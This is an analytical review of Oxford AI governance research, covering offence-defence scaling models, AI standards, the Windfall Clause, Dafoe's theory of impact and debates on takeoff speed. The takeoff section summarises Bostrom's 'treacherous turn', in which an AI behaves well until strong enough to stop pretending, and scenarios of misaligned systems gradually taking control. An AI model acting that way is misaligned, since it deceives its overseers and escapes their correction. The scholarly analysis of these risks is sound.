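This is good evidence of what the group worked on after Dafoe's 2018 agenda, but it does not show a fall, because neither list covers what FHI's researchers published in 2018 or earlier. A comparison would have to apply the same rule to those years, when the team was smaller and had different members. The count also gives a conference paper the same weight as a doctoral thesis and omits unpublished work, such as Ben Garfinkel's 2019 internal documents on arguments about AI risk. Readers can't tell from a one-paragraph summary why an author chose a subject. That requires reading the works themselves, three of which relate near-term policy levers to the future in very different ways.

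### How attack and defence change with investment

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how this balance changes as both sides invest more. Strategists had usually treated it as a fixed feature of an era's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and worked out how it changes as A and D grow in a constant ratio.

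Their simplest case concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains N flaws and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, where neither number exceeds N. The chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero days.

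If an attacker and a defender invest equally in searching for ten flaws, the attacker ends up with an average of 0.9 zero days when each side invests one unit and 2.5 when each invests five. The average falls back to 0.9 at nine units each and to zero at ten, when the defender finds every flaw. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

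They found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The border has ten possible points of attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs to outnumber the defenders two to one to break through. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so he spreads his forces evenly. If each side has two units, the defender has only 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units across in total. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every point and nobody gets through.

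In both cases the attacker profits from gaps, and the gaps close once the defender can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A fully defended point yields the attacker almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit at least one gap.
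- The attack as a whole succeeds to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If every interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the target, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. A ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this far from certain.

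AI matters to the argument because it makes investment cheaper to scale. Software costs little to copy, so automated tools could multiply the effort that attackers and defenders put into finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-run effect ambiguous. More effort might help attackers at first, but automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the long run, defenders should win if their tools can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. This analysis does not assume general intelligence or any view about when it will arrive. According to GovAI, the two researchers explained in an article summarising the work that AI that scales up existing capabilities is much easier to analyse than AI that introduces new ones. This was a methodological reason to take up open questions, whether or not they were the most important ones.

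The models are deliberately simple. They allow only one round of fighting, and the software model assumes that no new flaws appear. An appendix relaxes several of the assumptions, and the basic mechanism still holds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more practical problem, which is that the result matters only if companies invest in defence, since a defender who spends nothing will lose to any attacker who spends something.

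Later writers still disagree about the direction of the effect. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that frontier AI may disproportionately help attackers, whereas *Deception and Detection*, in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of asking which side is ahead, because the aim in either case is to push the balance towards defence. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2019 models, which are more about the level of investment at which defenders start to catch up than about who is ahead.

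### Standards that cross borders

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, a research affiliate of GovAI, warned that countries competing to attract AI companies might race to loosen their rules, and that a new international body to stop them would be hard to build. He proposed using existing bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, which had both begun work on AI standards.

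These standards are nominally voluntary, so the argument depends on what makes companies follow them. Cihon divides the standards by the incentives of the companies that use them. A network standard, such as the one for Wi-Fi, spreads by itself because every user gains when others adopt it. A standard that burdens a company to benefit others, such as a pollution standard, needs someone to enforce it. Governments can write it into regulations or purchasing contracts, multinational companies can demand it of their suppliers, and outside auditors can certify compliance. World Trade Organization rules add pressure by requiring national regulations to cite international standards. A safety practice can thus reach a country whose own government would not have thought to require it.

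Cihon's main example of a costly standard that spread is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. By 2017, companies in 171 countries had obtained more than 360,000 certifications, though certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. He acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

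For advanced AI, the most important limit on standards is that market pressure does little to make basic research safer, because laboratories don't sell that research to customers who could insist that it meet a standard. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for fundamental research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers, who were largely absent from the standards committees. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that fed into ISO's work. He urged the others to join before the process became as politicised as the one for 5G mobile networks.

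Cihon's proposal deals almost entirely with the institutions of 2019, but its footnotes show that he was also interested in how present-day policy would affect later AI. One places the report among work arguing that policy decisions today can have long-term implications. Another describes its policy goals as a bridge between current systems and research on superintelligent AI, and cites the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. Cihon hoped that standards for secure, explainable and fail-safe systems would draw funding away from opaque and unsafe methods, and that competing laboratories would learn to trust each other by following the same rules.

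Five years later, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) stated that AI standards still concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns. But it cites Cihon's report for this, so the claim is better evidence of his influence than of what the committees had done since 2019.

### A promise about extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The indicative threshold for a windfall was one company earning profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output in one year. The authors thought this unlikely but not implausible, and called the clause a "new policy lever" for a narrow set of improbable futures.

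The obligation works like a progressive income tax, in that each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The brackets are illustrative.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket to give away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose in 2060 the world economy produces $268 trillion and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world output. On the next $2.412 trillion, up to 1% of world output, it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion. The total payment is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only existing company in the second bracket or above.

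Company directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, so O'Keefe and his co-authors had to explain how directors could lawfully sign away such sums. They answered that American courts judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed that a company had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion and estimated the expected cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million. Their stated inputs, a 10% discount rate and yearly payments from 2060 onwards, give about $1 billion. The argument still holds, because either sum is tiny beside the profits at stake, but the higher figure makes the clause look less like ordinary corporate giving, since the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave $447 million.

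Signing a windfall clause has a low expected cost only while extreme profits are a remote prospect. Once a company has a serious chance of earning them, the expected cost rises steeply and its directors have good reason to refuse, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause in force before any firm reached that point. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which models the clause's effect on a race between companies, relies on the same timing. Firms can sign now, but the commitment begins to influence their decisions only when they come to believe that transformative AI is plausible. The clause could therefore be pursued in the present because the scenario it addressed was far off, and working on it did not imply a concern with near-term problems.

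Bostrom first proposed the idea of a windfall clause in *Superintelligence*, according to *Windfall Clause*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues opens instead with economists' comparisons between AI and electricity or the combustion engine. A few pages later, it quotes a long passage from the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on how a machine intelligence revolution could overwhelm existing institutions. On this subject, the group had changed how it introduced the problem more than how it understood the problem.

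An obvious alternative is to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but they call the clause "more presently actionable" because it requires persuading individual firms rather than political majorities. The clause could also send money across borders, which most taxes do not. It is less clear whether it would bind a company that had become immensely rich. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, warns that a court might award damages for a broken promise instead of ordering the company to keep it. It proposes that companies promise shares, which courts are more likely to make them hand over.

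### Four dimensions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

The Windfall Clause is awkward for anyone who divides the field into near-term and long-term research. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the division was itself the trouble. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at a Cambridge institute. They compared published definitions and found that writers used the two terms to run together four separate matters, each of them a matter of degree:

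- Capabilities: whether the research concerns current AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects far into the future.
- Certainty: whether the issues are well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether it covers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

Even a single author could switch between definitions. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this led people to neglect the long-term impacts of current systems, such as whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality irreversibly. They thought it also led to pointless arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey showing that few experts expected superhuman AI soon,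 but Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. They actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

They placed GovAI's research mostly among long-term impacts, but across capabilities ranging from current to very advanced. This placement fits the count of publications better than either label. They did not classify individual GovAI papers, but the three works fall roughly as follows on the dimensions they used.

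| Work | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Current systems and larger-scale versions of them | Near to medium term | Clear mechanism, uncertain application | From a single software flaw to an invasion |
| Cihon | Current systems up to advanced AI short of AGI | Immediate to long term | How standards spread is well understood, their effect on later research is not | From biased systems to existential threats |
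| O'Keefe and colleagues | Much more advanced | Probably decades away | Speculative | Extreme |

The Windfall Clause falls at the long-term end of all four dimensions, yet a company's board could adopt it tomorrow. The dimensions describe a problem and the reasons for caring about it, but not when somebody has to act. This matters because some of the opposition to long-term research was about action. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and asked how anyone could work on it productively. A step that can be taken in the near term answers Ng's question, provided that it would have some effect.

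### Whether the levers reach the future

A sceptic could say that the group assumed this connection without showing it, and the works lend that complaint some support. Garfinkel and Dafoe declined to draw specific conclusions about international security. Cihon's claim about long-term risk depends on standards redirecting research money, but he expected standards to be weakest in basic research. The Windfall Clause depends on a contract lasting through decades of upheaval, yet O'Keefe himself warned in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* that the transition to advanced AI might make earlier agreements useless or even harmful. Prunkl and Whittlestone, both friendly critics, praised Dafoe's agenda for being open about its focus on extreme risks but said it could have explained that focus more fully.

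According to GovAI's 2020 summary, Dafoe replied that the group was highly uncertain about the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem and so should build a diverse portfolio of expertise. Nobody can test a policy's long-run effects in advance, so it is more reasonable to ask that a policy be useful in many possible futures and do little damage in the rest. The Windfall Clause meets this standard fairly well, because a company that never earns a windfall pays little or nothing. Fail-safe design standards would be useful even if AI progress stopped, but standards in general are riskier. Cihon acknowledged that they make development more efficient and that some researchers feared this would encourage a race, though he thought safety standards and greater trust could offset the danger.

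The reply justifies working on a range of questions under uncertainty, but the sceptic is right that it does not show that any particular policy measure will still work when advanced AI arrives. The evidence so far shows only early influence. GovAI credits the Windfall Clause project with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI companies founded, but this falls well short of a company signing the clause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many questions remain open about how to steer the balance of attack and defence towards safety, seven years after Garfinkel and Dafoe published their models.

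## Dafoe's theory of impact for governance research

The case for a diverse portfolio comes from Dafoe's September 2020 essay, in which he tried to explain how research done years before advanced AI exists could improve what people later do about it. He wrote mainly for longtermists, many of whom had come to AI governance through work on superintelligence such as Bostrom's. He argued that the field should prepare for several quite different futures. He also argued that most of the benefit of governance research comes from the people it trains and connects, rather than from the papers they write.

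### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In what Dafoe calls the superintelligence perspective, the main danger is an AI agent with abilities vastly superior to ours. Researchers who take this view focus on the groups most likely to build such an agent, and on preventing a race in which each developer cuts corners on safety. Even if the agent is safe, its developer has to decide who will control it and how to share the wealth it creates, a problem Dafoe calls constitution design. He thought this perspective was most illuminating if takeoff was fast. He accepted that a superintelligence could by itself cause an existential catastrophe, but did not accept that a catastrophe required one.

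The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a large and varied population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. One of Dafoe's examples is *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a world of emulated human brains. The emulations displace biological humans from the economy, and competition keeps the emulations' living standards close to subsistence, without a superintelligence taking over at any particular moment.

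His other example is a model by Eric Drexler, a researcher at FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general intelligence could come from a collection of specialised services. He assumed that AI will gradually automate every human task, including the tasks that make up AI research, so each improvement would help to speed up the next. This intelligence explosion would happen across a whole research industry, without any single system having to rewrite itself. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could come to cover almost any task. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services.

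Translation illustrates why Drexler thought AI services would be safer. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. If its developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use no computation on anything else. Drexler concluded that self-improving general agents would add little that services could not already provide. He still saw risks in services, which could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from that January, Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he meant it as both a forecast and a recommendation.

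Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, doubted that the services would stay separate. In Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agreed that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman general agent. But he argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. Someone writing an essay has to keep the whole argument in mind, and Ngo could not see how several services would share that understanding. He also argued that competition would push humans out. Once a human chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep a person in the job, and its services may merge into a single system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

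The disagreement between Drexler and Ngo matters less for Dafoe's purposes than for Drexler's. Dafoe needed only a plausible future without a single agent at its centre, and Ngo's objection allows for years of such a future before the AI services merge. Governments and companies could still set rules during those years.

Most economists and policy analysts lean towards the general purpose technology perspective on AI. A general purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, has uses throughout the economy and prompts many further inventions. On this view, even mundane AI could reduce workers' share of income, make repression cheaper, concentrate markets in fewer companies and undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe regarded the three perspectives as compatible. Someone worried mainly about superintelligence may still want to know what the economy and international rivalries will be like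 when it emerges.

### Structural risk

The ecology and general purpose perspectives both draw attention to structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and institutions rather than from one actor's malice or error. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. In misuse, somebody uses a system unethically, for instance by making fake videos to disrupt politics. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to a person who should have acted differently.

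Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been smaller if one person had behaved better. If a more careful engineer or a better-motivated user would have greatly reduced it, the older categories work well. If the danger would have stayed about the same, its causes lie in the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as their designers intended, but on one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few of them wanted. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

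In the 2020 essay, Dafoe used the combustion engine as an example. It contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, and he argued that it is hard to blame any of these on one person's negligence or ill will, or to find a moment just beforehand when someone could have prevented the harm. Blitzkrieg fits this argument less well, because particular governments chose to invade their neighbours. The argument applies better to how engines made fast attacks more tempting than to the attacks themselves.

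Structural causes can work in two directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can change how people build AI. If AI helped one country find another's missiles and submarines, for example, both might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the second direction with a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

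The crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, therefore treats structure as a perspective people can take on any risk, so nobody can sensibly say what percentage of AI risk is structural. People can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or whether changing those incentives would reduce it more than another measure would.

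### The argument for a broad portfolio

Dafoe does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

- Existential risk from AI is distributed across many scenarios, and the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence is only one of them.
- In most of these scenarios, existing governments, companies and international bodies will do much to shape the outcome.
- Nobody can yet tell which scenario will occur.
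- The field should therefore build expertise on many subjects and close ties with computer scientists, social scientists and policymakers.

To support the claim about scenarios, Dafoe describes several routes to catastrophe that do not require a superintelligence. A shift in power between countries could lead to war by making it hard for them to trust each other's promises. Competition could force countries and companies to sacrifice whatever slows them down, including privacy and equality, a process he calls value erosion. Some of these dangers are existential risk factors, which raise the chance of catastrophe indirectly. Dafoe compares them to smoking, because reducing smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than investing in chemotherapy.

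These examples show that other routes are possible, but not that they are likely, and the only risk estimates Dafoe cites suggest that unaligned AI is the greater danger. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. On those figures, reducing the risk from unaligned AI by a hundredth would do as much good as eliminating the risk from nuclear war. Even if AI doubled the nuclear risk, it would add only another 1 in 1,000. Ord's numbers are rough personal judgements, and unaligned AI could itself result from a structural problem such as a race between companies. But anyone who accepts them should expect structural research to do most of its good by making unaligned AI less likely.

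The premise about institutions is more secure, because even a company that builds a superintelligence will do so under some government and with competitors. But Dafoe also observes that existing institutions are often badly suited to managing disruption. An institution's failure can matter a great deal, and a researcher who understands the institution thoroughly may still be unable to change it.

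Uncertainty alone does not justify a broad portfolio. Suppose three equally bad scenarios have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each year of work on a scenario reduces its harm by the same amount. The best plan is to spend every year on the most likely one. Spreading the effort is better only if the first years of work on a scenario achieve more than later years. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of the time spent, the best division of time is about 66%, 24% and 10%.

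Dafoe does not state this assumption, but it is reasonable for a field he describes as new and neglected. The first expert on how AI affects nuclear command systems probably adds more than the fiftieth expert on superintelligence. By the same reasoning, a broad portfolio should still favour the more likely scenarios, and a researcher who expected a fast takeoff would divide it differently from one who did not.

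Dafoe concedes that breadth makes it harder to set priorities. Somebody who gives every subject a little weight has more to compare than somebody who dismisses most of them. Dafoe offers no rule for making these comparisons and recommends continued deliberation. The difficulty persisted, and a later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, found that the field still lacked clarity, internally and externally, about its different research programmes.

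### How research helps people decide

The essay's other argument rests on what Dafoe calls an asset-decision model, in which research produces assets that later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get them heard.

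Dafoe contrasts two views of where the value of research lies. In the product model, funders pay mainly for written answers to specific questions. This suits applied research with a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. In the field-building model, which he prefers, most of the value comes from training researchers, bringing in experts from other subjects and helping thoughtful people gain authority. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. For technical research on AI safety, he thinks the product matters more but still accounts for less than half of the value.

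Dafoe gives no data for the 80%, so it is best read as the judgement of an experienced research director. He lists the other assets that research produces but does not say how he weighed them against the papers. His own experience somewhat supports the estimate, since he had learned a lot about the international control of AI that he could apply to a new situation but found hard to write down.

The 20% figure is hard to interpret because written products help create the other assets. Researchers become experts by trying to answer questions, and gain authority when others find their answers good. Dafoe recognises this, and says that the best way to build the field may still be to emphasise good research products. He compares this with public funding of basic science, where governments award grants largely on the merits of the proposed research but justify the spending by its by-products, such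 as trained people, networks of talent and spin-off companies. If the field could not grow without its papers, removing them would destroy far more than 20% of the value.

Better evidence could come from reconstructing a sample of important decisions about AI and finding out whether the people who made them relied on a particular document, an adviser's judgement or neither. Another study could follow researchers who narrowly won a fellowship and compare them with those who narrowly missed one. If decision-makers relied mostly on specific papers, or if the fellows ended up no closer to important decisions than the others, the 80% figure would look too high.

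Dafoe's own career fits the model. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that before joining DeepMind he had been informally advising its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and another co-founder, Shane Legg. He moved because he could understand their decisions better from inside the company and advise more of the people who made them. His account does not show that DeepMind made better decisions as a result.

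The essay's two arguments are in tension. The asset-decision model works by improving the decisions of particular people, but if a risk is structural, improving one actor's decisions should leave it much the same. A well-advised company, for example, may still have to keep up with a badly advised rival. The arguments are compatible only if some decisions change the structure itself, as when governments agree on a treaty. Dafoe's main example is an attempt at such a change.

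### The international control of nuclear weapons, 1945–46

Dafoe predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". He thought the planning would still be useful, because it would leave people better prepared to write a new plan when they needed one. He cited the history of the atomic bomb as evidence. H. G. Wells imagined such weapons in 1913 and helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, to foresee that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have predicted, such as disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb and the personalities of a few officials.

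Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) later studied the episode in detail in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The most serious proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the US State Department. It called for an international authority that would own the world's uranium supply, run every dangerous plant and provide safe fuel for national power stations. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a staged process. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

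President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and demanded a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

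Dafoe concluded that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know to the circumstances and whom people in power trust. The history only partly supports this. It is weak evidence about plans written many years ahead, because hardly anyone had written one. Secrecy kept most people from thinking about the problem before August 1945, and the detailed proposals date from the following months. The plans that failed were therefore recent, and experts had drafted the best of them.

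The experts' record is mixed. Oppenheimer was the only member of his committee who knew enough physics to design the scheme, and scientists predicted the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately than General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project. In late 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version of a plan by the science administrator Vannevar Bush. But Oppenheimer's scheme relied on "denaturing", adding an isotope to reactor fuel to make it useless for weapons, which turned out to be impossible. Oppenheimer also made such a poor impression at his first private meeting with Truman that the president kept him away from policy afterwards. The scientists were unhappy when Truman appointed Baruch, but they had no effective response.

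Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin was set on having his own bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their lead for years. The Soviet Union would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its existence. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the episode to superintelligent AI, draws a similar lesson, that excellent people can negotiate in good faith and still achieve nothing.

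Dafoe therefore illustrated the value of prepared experts with a case in which, by his later account, better expertise would probably not have been enough. He and Zaidi warn that this is a single case, and recommend learning mainly from the decisions made along the way rather than from the result. Those decisions are better evidence that access matters than that breadth does. The scientists had technical knowledge and great public prestige, but they were outside the president's inner circle.

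### Could the theory turn out to be wrong?

A sceptic might object that no outcome could disprove the theory. If a well-prepared adviser helped to avert a disaster, Dafoe could say the investment was worthwhile. If the disaster happened anyway, he could say the field needed more advisers or better access. Even if an old plan succeeded, he could credit the people who had learned from writing it.

The best reply is that no single event can refute the essay's advice about investment under uncertainty, but evidence could contradict the narrower claims on which that advice depends. If governments adopted an AI agreement that closely followed a blueprint from 2020, Dafoe's prediction about early plans would be wrong. If researchers from the field rarely reached positions where they could advise anyone, the field-building model would lose most of its appeal.

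Dafoe adds in a note that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem grows clearer and more urgent, and is most appropriate when someone has to draft a new institution's constitution. So written work should become more valuable as governments move from discussing AI to making rules for it, and the 80% estimate, made in 2020, should now be too high.

Testing whether good advisers produce better decisions is much harder, since nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Researchers could make this easier by stating in advance which decisions they hope to influence and what they would count as success. Dafoe's essay does this only in general terms, so parts of the theory can be tested, but he left most of the tests for others to design.

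### The perspectives after 2020

In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe kept the general purpose perspective and replaced the other two with perspectives on AI as an information technology and as an intelligence technology. Like other information technologies, AI has high fixed costs and low running costs. Training a model often costs orders of magnitude more than running a copy, which favours a few large companies. Intelligence technologies, in his broad sense, include markets and bureaucracies as well as machines. Rulers have long struggled to control generals and ministers who knew more than they did, and Dafoe treated the control of advanced AI as a harder version of that problem. He thought the intelligence technology perspective was the least developed of his new perspectives but arguably revealed the most important effects.

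The 2020 perspectives described different futures, so researchers had to judge how likely each one was. That judgment is less pressing with the 2022 lenses, because the same AI system can have the properties they describe at once. Researchers still have to choose which problems to study, and Dafoe recommended "scalable governance", or work on present problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later. This turns the idea of a near-term lever into a rule for setting priorities, which the essay had lacked. The ecology perspective no longer has its own heading, but a section on value erosion covers its main concern and again cites Hanson.

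Dafoe also described structural risk with a simple mathematical model. Suppose two countries race for powerful AI, each accepting more and more risk until one gives up. In a standard version of this game, the prize is worth between 0 and 1 to each side, with every value equally likely, so it is worth 1/2 on average. Each side then loses an average of 1/6, a third of the prize's average value. Dafoe infers that leaders who cared as much about winning as about avoiding nuclear war might rationally accept a 33% chance of nuclear war. This figure is an average, so a leader who valued the prize unusually highly would accept more risk. The model does not assume that anyone is malicious or careless. Dafoe thought a real race could be much worse, because each side might overestimate the safety of its own systems and think its rival was the reckless one.

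A governance course still used the chapter in autumn 2025, but recent research agendas do not follow its scheme closely. The 2025 agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with its productivity threshold, is closest to the general purpose perspective, because economists developed that concept largely to explain productivity growth. The same economists' conference volume is closer to the superintelligence perspective. Signore Galilei also writes about superintelligence, but suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than placing a dangerous technology under a powerful monopoly.

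## Did beliefs about takeoff change?

Dafoe thought the superintelligence perspective was most illuminating if takeoff was fast, so a researcher who stopped expecting a fast takeoff would have had good reason to study other things as well. If this is what happened in Oxford, three claims should hold:

- Research on a single superintelligence is most useful if one AI system suddenly pulls far ahead of all the others.
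- The group's researchers came to think such a jump less likely than they had before.
- They broadened their work for that reason.

Whether there will be a jump in AI capabilities matters to the choice of subject, and people close to the group probably became less confident that one would happen. But the group's broader approach seems to be at least as old as the best-known arguments against a jump, so it is hard to attribute the change to those arguments.

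### Why a jump matters

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) gives the clearest account of how the older research depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He set out the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and asked what would remain of it if AI improved gradually. He wrote the essay in February 2019 while working at GovAI, and credited many of its ideas to Ben Garfinkel.

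Adamczewski found that Bostrom's argument relied on a discontinuity at three points. First, a single system can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far more capable than every other system. Second, developers can usually learn from their mistakes, but they cannot solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue what people want) this way if the first serious mistake is also the last. Third, Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If progress were gradual, people would presumably catch weaker systems attempting this and failing.

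Other writers had since dropped the discontinuity but kept the concern about alignment. They argued that misaligned systems could gradually take control of the future as companies and governments came to depend on them. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. These dangers closely resemble those in Dafoe's agenda, and Adamczewski thought none of them depended crucially on a discontinuity. He also thought that they were rarely existential in scale, and that they had been worked out in less detail than Bostrom's.

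The newer concerns may depend on a sudden jump in capability more than this suggests. A reader replying to *A shift in arguments for AI risk* pointed out that countries have most reason to race if they expect such a jump to benefit whoever achieves it first.

Researchers may also become less confident that a jump will happen without changing what they work on. Adamczewski noted that some people might prioritise AI because of a possible jump even if they thought it improbable, since they saw no other way to affect the long-term future. Another reader suspected that many people in the field simply thought a jump was unlikely, but likely enough to prepare for. If a researcher's estimate falls from 40% to 20%, the expected value of preparing for a jump halves, which should change the researcher's plans only if some other project was already more than half as valuable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn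 had similarly argued that their chapter was worth reading for anyone who gave superintelligence some positive probability.

### The case against a jump

Two influential arguments for gradual progress came out in February 2018. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, published Katja Grace's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* on 23 February. The next day, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posted his essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

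Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Christiano's main argument was that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected somebody to build the worse version first, and the world to be changing rapidly already by the time AGI arrived. He thought the history of technology mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

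The best counter-argument Christiano knew of compared humans with chimpanzees. A fairly small evolutionary change made humans vastly more powerful, so a small improvement might do the same for AI. He replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will deliberately make their systems useful. An AI system slightly below human level would thus be much more useful than a chimpanzee. He answered the argument from self-improvement similarly, saying that someone will build a system that improves itself more slowly before anyone builds one that improves itself very quickly.

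AI Impacts studied the question through the history of technology, measuring each discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Chess programs, for example, jumped a little over five years ahead in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare on any measure that people had been trying to improve. The researchers had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases.

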